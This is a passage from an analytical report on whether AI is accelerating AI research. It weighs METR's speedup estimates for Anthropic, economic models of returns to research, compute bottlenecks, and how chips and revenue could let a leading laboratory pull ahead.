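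A different baseline could still raise the figure to 2. METR compares October 2026 with a period in which Anthropic already used some AI, while the research multiplier is measured against a laboratory that uses none. If AI had already made Anthropic 1.15 times as fast in the earlier period (an illustrative number), a further 1.75-fold speedup would bring the full multiplier to about 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic could reply that a few months of faster progress are not yet a sustained doubling.

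Other figures from Anthropic measure AI's performance on particular coding tasks, so they don't translate directly into a multiplier for research as a whole. In one recurring test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026.

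In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the classification may be unreliable. Even if it is accurate, the figure measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If that 26 per cent had once taken 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the laboratory would be 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also assists with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, since supervision takes time.

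### OpenAI and the other laboratories

OpenAI's evidence is harder to quantify. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

The intern also needs a lot of help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A six-hour task that needs 20 minutes of a person's help can still save most of a day. But the announcement mainly shows that the system can do such tasks, and a laboratory could reach the same milestone whether AI multiplied its research speed by 1.2 or by 2.

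Ramez Naam, the technology writer who found that task lengths inside AI companies are much shorter than AI 2027 predicts, draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He argues, in effect, that if AI were rapidly taking over research, it should be getting visibly better at the research OpenAI does, not only at tidy benchmark problems.

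Naam's reading is more useful for checking claims about full automation than for checking METR's estimate, which mostly reflects AI that assists people. His figures come from OpenAI and Google, so they don't measure how useful Anthropic's newest models are to Anthropic.

OpenAI's data from November are more directly comparable. They showed only a small increase in OpenAI's rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. This could mean that Anthropic's AI is more useful for research, or that Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly before. METR's result of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation.

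Whether a leader pulls away depends more on the difference in speed-up between laboratories than on Anthropic's own speed-up. Suppose AI makes one laboratory 1.7 times as fast for a year and its rival only 1.1 times as fast. If nothing leaks between them, the first gains 0.6 years of normal progress on the second. If both are 1.7 times as fast, neither gains on the other. The evidence from late 2026 is compatible with either case.

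Less is public about the remaining developers. Naam's task length for Google measures reliability on single tasks, not the company's pace of research. Benchmark scores from Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories show how good their released models are, but not how much of the work AI did or how capable their unreleased models are. Three unreleased models were enough to raise the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9.

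## Whether faster research keeps producing faster research

METR's evidence suggests that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A laboratory whose speedup stayed at 1.7 would gain on slower rivals but would not build a runaway lead. That would require the speedup to keep rising, even though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

### The condition for a runaway

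Economists often describe this contest with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of a laboratory's software, meaning how much it can do with a given number of chips, and let L be the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^a

The left side is the speed at which the software improves, and c scales that speed. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. At a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

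growth rate = c × L^a / A^b

Suppose a and b are both 1, and a laboratory triples its research effort once. Its software starts to improve three times as fast. But growth slows as A rises, and once the software is three times as efficient, the growth rate is back to its original level. The speed-up from a one-off increase is temporary unless research effort keeps growing.

AI researchers could supply that growth. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of L gives:

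growth rate = c × A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, each improvement raises the growth rate, so the next one comes sooner. (This is the earlier growth equation with k = a − b.) Researchers usually quote the ratio a/b, which they call r, or the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and growth accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

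In the table, 100 AI researchers take a month to double their own efficiency, and a is 1. Each further doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, which is 2.69 times at r = 0.7 and 1.59 times at r = 1.5.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Researcher-months needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | Researcher-months needed, r = 1.5 | Time, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 1 month | 100 | 1 month |
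| Second | 200 | 269 | 1.35 months | 159 | 0.79 months |
| Third | 400 | 725 | 1.81 months | 252 | 0.63 months |

Improvements get harder to find whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. At r = 0.7, the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. At r = 1.5, the workforce grows faster, so each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the one before.

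Duplicated work would make both outcomes less extreme. If a were 0.5 and b were one third, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take only 11 per cent less time than the last.

World population growth is a real example of the accelerating case. By Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and also came up with more ideas for growing food.

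### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors takes more and more research effort. In the model, this means that b is above zero, but it doesn't show whether b is larger than a.

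The value of r can be well above 1 even in an industry where ideas are getting harder to find, such as computer chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) put r for computing hardware at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those figures may be too high, because mass production also made chips cheaper. Better chips did not produce more chip engineers, so the high r did not lead to runaway progress.

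Most of the evidence for software comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which compares growth in research effort with efficiency gains in five fields. The table combines their 90 per cent intervals with the central estimates that Eth and Davidson quote from their work.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
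| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Of the four intervals, only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, but Erdil and colleagues consider even that evidence weak because they could not correct for the effect of progress on research effort. For instance, programmers may have joined a chess project because it was already improving quickly.

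The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but it counts researchers by who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, which ignores changes in their ability. It also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the loop in the model depends on the compute needed to run one. The two may well fall together, since OpenAI found that the compute needed for training halved every 16 months and the compute needed for running halved every 15. None of the five estimates is for large language models, but Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI that suggested an r at least as high for those.

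Eth and Davidson adjust these figures in both directions. They think r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities as well as lower costs. Their best guess is then between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and find the easy improvements at each new scale. These adjustments are guesses, and they are large enough to change the answer. Eth and Davidson put the chance that progress in software alone would keep accelerating at 30 to 60 per cent.

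### How far it could run

Even if r starts above 1, it has to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. At r = 1.5, with a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 4.4 months and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Another ten doublings make it a million times as efficient and take only 13 more days. How far away the limit is therefore makes an enormous difference to where the explosion ends, and very little to how long it lasts. (In practice r would probably fall gradually, which would stretch out the later doublings.)

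Nobody knows how much more efficient AI training can become. Eth and Davidson argue that there is a lot of room for improvement by comparing AI with the brain. On common estimates, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. AI training would therefore have to become about 100 times as efficient to match human learning, and designs more efficient than the brain may be possible.

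Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to quantify the limit by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's. They then ran a simulation that draws its inputs at random from ranges, which for r, according to Forethought, ran from 0.4 to 3.6 with an estimate of 1.2. Davidson later conceded to a reader that the uncertainty about the limit was much larger than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also have to include limits not far above human level, so the simulation is a weak guide to the chances of either a very large explosion or a small one. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also says it is unknown at what point friction starts to slow AI research.

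Training time for each new model may slow the loop before it gets near any such limit, unless training runs get shorter. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. If each takes 90 per cent as long, they will fit into 20 months. But a laboratory that uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training has less left to improve its models.

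Burtsev derives a related speed limit. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes three months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50 per cent every three months, however many chips or researchers the laboratory adds.

### When people still do part of the work

In the model so far, AIs do all the research. If people still have to do some essential tasks, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up. In Eth and Davidson's example, AI does 95 per cent of the tasks and human researchers concentrate on the other 5 per cent. Those tasks then get 20 times as much effort as before, so research can become at most 20 times as fast.

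While the automated share stays at 95 per cent, a better AI adds nothing, and the twentyfold gain gradually wears off, like the tripling of effort above. Twentyfold is also a generous estimate, because it assumes everyone is equally good at the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson note that researchers specialise and would find it hard to retrain.

The loop is less fragile if AI work can partly replace human work. In the simplest formula of this kind, with s for AI's share of the work and H for human effort:

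L = A^s × H^(1−s)

If H is constant, growth accelerates when s × r is above 1. AI would need to do more than two thirds of the work at r = 1.5, and more than 83 per cent at r = 1.2. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough. Runaway growth could therefore begin while people were still doing a substantial part of the research, provided that AI could make up for their slower work.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If it makes the step a thousand times as efficient, the total is still just over $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts of progress "growth spurts", which can look self-sustaining but stall when the step AI can't improve accounts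 for nearly all the cost.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that points to that kind of stall. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Returns from paying people fell much more slowly. However, the agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task.

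Anthropic has found that its Claude models are getting better at deciding what to do next in a research project, a task that seems more distinctively human. Models from 2025 beat human researchers at this half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. If AI keeps improving at such decisions, fewer of the essential tasks will remain for people.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

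In the simple model, research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR replaces this assumption with a chain of three links that a laboratory could try to measure. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

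The group put the first elasticity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop can sustain itself only if those seven points triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

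There is almost no direct evidence on that last link, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough check. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Seven points would then raise research effort about 1.85-fold, well short of the necessary tripling. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

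The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they say. If METR's estimate of 1.7 for the whole laboratory is a better guide, each of the same 16 points gives only about 3 per cent. This makes their conclusion seem more likely to be right.

But both figures are averages over a period that began when AI gave little help, and the latest models may add much more per point. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting twice the productivity that staff had reported with Mythos 5. That doubling would put the gain per point above the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR had good reasons to distrust those polls, so they don't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the current figure could be above 15 per cent even if the average is 9.

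The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues get their first elasticity by dividing one growth rate by another, a method that Erdil and colleagues think substantially overstates the returns in computer chess. A lower elasticity would raise the threshold. But Cunningham's group also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent from the staff survey would be enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling out a runaway.

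Companies hold much of the missing data. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. AI has evidently become more valuable to its researchers. But this growth also means that research inputs are growing faster, and if algorithmic progress doesn't speed up to match, the returns to research are falling. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish the pace of algorithmic progress and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI workers.

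Revenue could also strengthen the loop. A more capable model brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies, and in their model it can lead to self-sustaining growth at a laboratory when better algorithms alone would not. This process is slower than improving algorithms because it depends on building more chips.

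### What r means for the leader

If the time lead stays fixed, the leader's advantage in capability grows when r is above 1 and shrinks toward zero when r is below 1. On the path in the first table, a leader one month ahead has software twice as efficient as the follower's when the follower automates its research. Three months later, the leader's software is about 10 times as efficient as the follower's if r = 1.5, and 1.4 times as efficient if r = 0.7.

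An r slightly below 1 can still give the leader a large temporary advantage. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and automation is so productive that the first doubling takes three days. Software then doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they equate with about five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. A follower three months behind would trail by about 16 doublings when it automated its own research. The gap would shrink to about seven doublings after another three months and about three by the end of the leader's first year, so the leader's best opportunity to use its advantage would come very early.

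Cunningham and colleagues think that, at first, AI progress is more likely to sustain its own acceleration in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A leader could then have far better algorithms than its rivals but only a modest advantage in everything else.

If software alone falls short, AI could also accelerate its own progress by designing better chips and, with robots, by building them. Forethought estimates r at about 4 for chip design and adds the values for the different loops, so the total could exceed 1 even if r for software were 0.5. But the benefits would be harder for one laboratory to keep. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software-only explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, but they expect power to be spread across many countries and industries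 if the explosion also needs chip design and production.

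## Limits set by computing power and experiments

A laboratory that automates its research could soon have a million researchers, but it would still have the same chips. Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model with it, which takes computing power and time. The simple model behind r accounts only for researchers, so it omits these limits.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments at a time, and each one takes a week. Its staff can plan about 100 a week, so neither people nor chips are idle. Then it gets a million AI researchers, which can plan a million experiments a week, but its chips can still run only 100 at a time. The AIs can pick the most promising experiments, stop failing runs early and get the same answers from smaller models. If this makes each hour of chip time ten times as informative, research goes ten times as fast. But once they run out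 of such savings, another million researchers would not speed it up further. Progress would then slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out this objection and answers it. Automated researchers also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish compute for experiments, for inference (running the AIs) and for training final models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among the three. Theorists often set this problem aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves shortages of experiment and training compute to future research.

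### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

speed of research = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both are measured relative to today's level, so the speed is 1 when both are 1. The weight α reflects how much compute matters, and the substitution parameter ρ reflects how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

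When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the sum inside the brackets approaches α, so the speed can never exceed α^(1/ρ). If chips and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5), this limit is 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
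| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, the speeds range only from 1.8 to 3.2, so early speed-ups from AI are weak evidence of how high the ceiling is. With a fixed supply of chips, a speed-up of 1.7, about what METR's findings suggest for Anthropic, would take roughly three times the labour if ρ = 0 and nearly six times if ρ = −1. Nobody can measure Anthropic's effective labour well enough to tell which of these values is closer.

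The ceiling is very sensitive to both ρ and α, the weight on chips, although Davidson treats α as less important. At ρ = −0.2, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling to 3,125, while raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 6. In the poll behind AI 2027's multipliers, the median guess was that research would run at 60 per cent of its normal pace with a tenth of the chips. At ρ = −0.2, that implies a weight just under 0.2 and a ceiling in the thousands. The forecasters' own lower figure of 40 per cent implies a ceiling of about 200.

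Most estimates of ρ come from other parts of the economy. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights limits the speedup in research to somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. In a post he quotes, Epoch AI used American manufacturing as an example. The elasticity there is 0.7, so ρ is about −0.4 and research could go at most about six times as fast. Epoch concluded that a runaway with this value would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. It also knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

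### An estimate from laboratories' spending

A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to provide one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's headcount, wages, research compute and the price it paid for computing power. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should respond by buying many more chips per researcher.

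The companies bought much more compute, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per researcher, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

But AI models had also grown enormously. By 2024, a chip that could test a realistic model in 2016 could test only models far smaller than the leading ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran the analysis again, measuring chips by how many experiments they could support at close to the size of the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An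 elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

The two results are far apart, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they say the second estimate "could be badly wrong". That estimate is also imprecise, since the wider of the two standard errors they report would allow a true elasticity of about 0.7, the same as in manufacturing.

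Their model does show clearly what is at stake for a runaway on fixed chips:

- If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If it is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If it is below 1, no value of r is enough to keep growth accelerating forever. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

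Few estimates of r are high enough for the middle case. Of the five earlier estimates, only the one for SAT solvers is above 2, and newer work by Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Eth and Davidson's best guess for r already includes some allowance for growing compute, so applying the full penalty to their figure again would be wrong. Even if r is below 1, software could improve very quickly for a while before research came near the ceiling.

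### Whether smaller experiments are enough

Davidson thinks factories are a bad guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while a runaway would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also reflect extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers learn a lot from tiny models, while a washing machine manufacturer can't learn much from making tiny machines.

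Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. This may take human organisations decades, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

Another of his reasons is that the economists' range implies ceilings he finds implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited expert labour, he doubts any ceiling below 10 and is somewhat sceptical of ceilings below 30. That puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. These estimates are guesses about a situation nobody has seen, and he partly relies on the same survey of eight people that AI 2027's forecasters used. He also concludes that the exact value in this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold,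 but in the table the speeds at −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

Davidson gives most weight to the argument that there are several ways to improve AI, and that a runaway needs only one that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments. A laboratory might extrapolate from small tests, design far better experiments, or build better tools around the models it already has. The objection holds only if a shortage of chips blocks every such route, as it does in the production function. Davidson offers these as possibilities and does not show that any could sustain a runaway.

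Davidson's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His later simulation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, suggests a smaller acceleration. With compute held constant, overall AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach thirty times without a major change in how AI works.

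Whether a fixed stock of chips limits automated research largely depends on how large the experiments have to be. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A laboratory whose AI research was speeding itself up would therefore get more experiments as well as more researchers. A sceptic can reply that the best model also improves, and that a laboratory has to test models nearly as large as its next one to learn about it. On this view, efficiency doesn't change how many models of that size the chips can run.

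Davidson answers that the supply of near-frontier experiments has already fallen a lot over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he believes it did not. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, which could have masked a milder bottleneck.

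Small experiments may also miss techniques that work only on larger models. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Such a model might be too weak to respond to the training at all. Another participant suggested that a laboratory could train its best model with a thousandth of its available compute, giving up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, and then run many experiments near that smaller scale. If research there went ten times as fast, the laboratory would soon make up the loss.

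### Algorithms that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better algorithms help as much at small scale as at large scale. The usual estimate is that improvements between 2012 and 2023 made language model training 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, undid the improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Undoing all of them, including the move from an older type of network called the LSTM to the Transformer behind today's models, increased the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

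Then they trained both types of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew as they aimed for better models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that, at 2023 levels of compute, the historical improvements they studied together give a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improvements give larger gains at larger scale.

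If this is right, a good part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from buying more chips, while the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would lose that part of the progress, however many AI researchers it had. The history of the second improvement also supports the sceptics. An influential 2020 study had recommended the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because its experiments were too small.

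However, the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, so their result for 2023 rests on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, used data on existing models and found that scale-dependent improvements of this kind were negligible. Gundlach's experiments also give Davidson some support, because the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible across the very small models they tested. Clever researchers may be able to find scale-dependent improvements with little computing power, even if they need a lot of chips to benefit from them.

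### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining a company with less labour. SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp all get the same total computing power, measured in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
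| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | The median at a frontier company | A frontier company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million H100s | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future frontier company. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week, despite its huge data centres. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total in a tenth of its year or less. He argues that if losing that much labour is so damaging, gaining a similar amount should help about as much. He expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

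The production function can be used to test this symmetry. After Greenblatt's allowance for crowding, and ignoring quality, each step changes labour by a factor of about 160. With equal weights and ρ = 0, SlowCorp is about 13 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp about 13 times faster. At ρ = −0.2, SlowCorp is 23 times slower but AutomatedCorp only 7 times faster. At ρ = −1, SlowCorp is 80 times slower and AutomatedCorp only twice as fast. So someone can consistently expect SlowCorp to be far slower than NormalCorp without expecting AutomatedCorp to be faster by anything like the same factor.

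Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection. A farm with a hundredth of its water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Companies also keep their staff and chips in rough balance, so they could already be at the point where adding more of only one helps little. Greenblatt doubts that the effect is large, because the field's compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any obvious change in which input was scarce. He adds that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same objection about human researchers, and would be wrong if our research is really that much faster than theirs.

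Settling this would take experiments. A laboratory could give similar teams different amounts of computing power, or different amounts of AI help on the same chips, and compare what they discover. Greenblatt and Lifland think varying labour in this way could work, but are much less confident that anyone can find the answer by reasoning about how research is done today.

### What METR found at Anthropic

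The closest thing to an inside view comes from METR, which tentatively found in November 2026 that no significant bottleneck was in sight at Anthropic for the next 12 months. METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says its confidence is low because its view of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

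METR was judging whether progress could continue under normal conditions, with Anthropic still adding chips. Runaway progress on a fixed number of chips would make computing power for experiments much scarcer. The finding is therefore good evidence against a shortage so severe that AI can't help at all, but even a confident finding would be weak evidence about whether research could go 10 or 30 times as fast.

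### How chips decide who leads

If experiments are the bottleneck, automation brings each laboratory close to the maximum research speed its chips allow. In the production function, that maximum is proportional to K, so a laboratory with twice the chips can go twice as fast.

Suppose the leader automates its research three months before a follower that has twice as many chips for experiments, and each laboratory reaches its maximum research speed as soon as it automates. When the follower automates, the leader has already made three months of progress at full speed. The follower makes the same progress in half the time, so it catches up after another three months and then overtakes the leader. With only 25 per cent more chips, it would take a year to catch up. These times don't depend on how high the maximum speed is, because raising it speeds up both laboratories equally.

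A leader with more chips can widen its lead in the same way. If the follower starts three months behind and has half as many chips, then a year after it automates, it will need another 18 months to reach the level the leader has by then. The lead in time grows because of the leader's extra chips, and its better AI matters only for the first three months.

If labour can easily replace chips, a hardware advantage is worth much less. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips running them. A follower with twice the chips can therefore match a leader whose software is twice as efficient. But when r is 1.5, a leader one month ahead went from twice the follower's efficiency to about ten times in three months. To keep up, the follower would have to multiply its chips by five over those three months.

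Scale-dependent algorithms, which bring larger gains when used with more computing power, give the developer with more chips a further advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that past algorithmic progress seems to have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. A follower that copies the leader's new method may therefore get only a fraction of the benefit if it has much less computing power than the leader, or a larger benefit than the leader if it has more.

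A laboratory's total chip holdings are only a rough guide to the computing power it has for experiments, since it also needs chips for customers and final training runs, and the available figures are themselves rough. Greenblatt and Lifland's post from spring 2025 describes 200,000 H100s as 1.5 to 3 times less than OpenAI had, which implies that OpenAI had 300,000 to 600,000. Press reports that Amodei cited a few months earlier said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. If the chips were comparable, OpenAI had 6 to 12 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. These figures go out of date quickly. If holdings grew as fast as the computing power used to train notable models, they would increase eightfold in 18 months, and a company that expanded more slowly than its rivals could easily have fallen behind them.

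### From revenue to chips

A leader can also spend the revenue from a better model on more chips. This second loop can continue even when a shortage of experiments has stopped the software feedback loop.

Suppose two laboratories start with equal stocks of chips. The leader's sales let it expand its stock by 60 per cent a year, while the follower manages 30 per cent. After two years the leader has about 1.5 times as many chips, and if experiments are the bottleneck, its research goes about 1.5 times as fast. The growth rates are illustrative, but this loop from sales to chips to faster research works over years, because companies have to order chips, build data centres and find electricity before the money affects research.

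Anthropic's recent growth shows how strong the first half of the loop can be. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that its revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. He did not expect this to last, because there is not enough computing power to serve so many new customers, and Anthropic can raise its prices only so far.

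That shortage weakens the second half of the loop. If suppliers have already promised their chips to others, a company with a better model and plenty of money still has to wait. Until it gets more, the chips it uses to serve customers aren't available to its researchers. A follower with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. And a company like Google can pay for expansion with money from its other businesses, even if its AI isn't ahead.

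## Whether followers can buy the leader's research tools

The companies with the best AI models also sell them. Their customers can pay for coding agents (models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision) much like the ones the companies' own researchers use. A follower could therefore buy much of the leader's speed-up without first building an equally good model. The forecast behind AI 2027 leaves this out.

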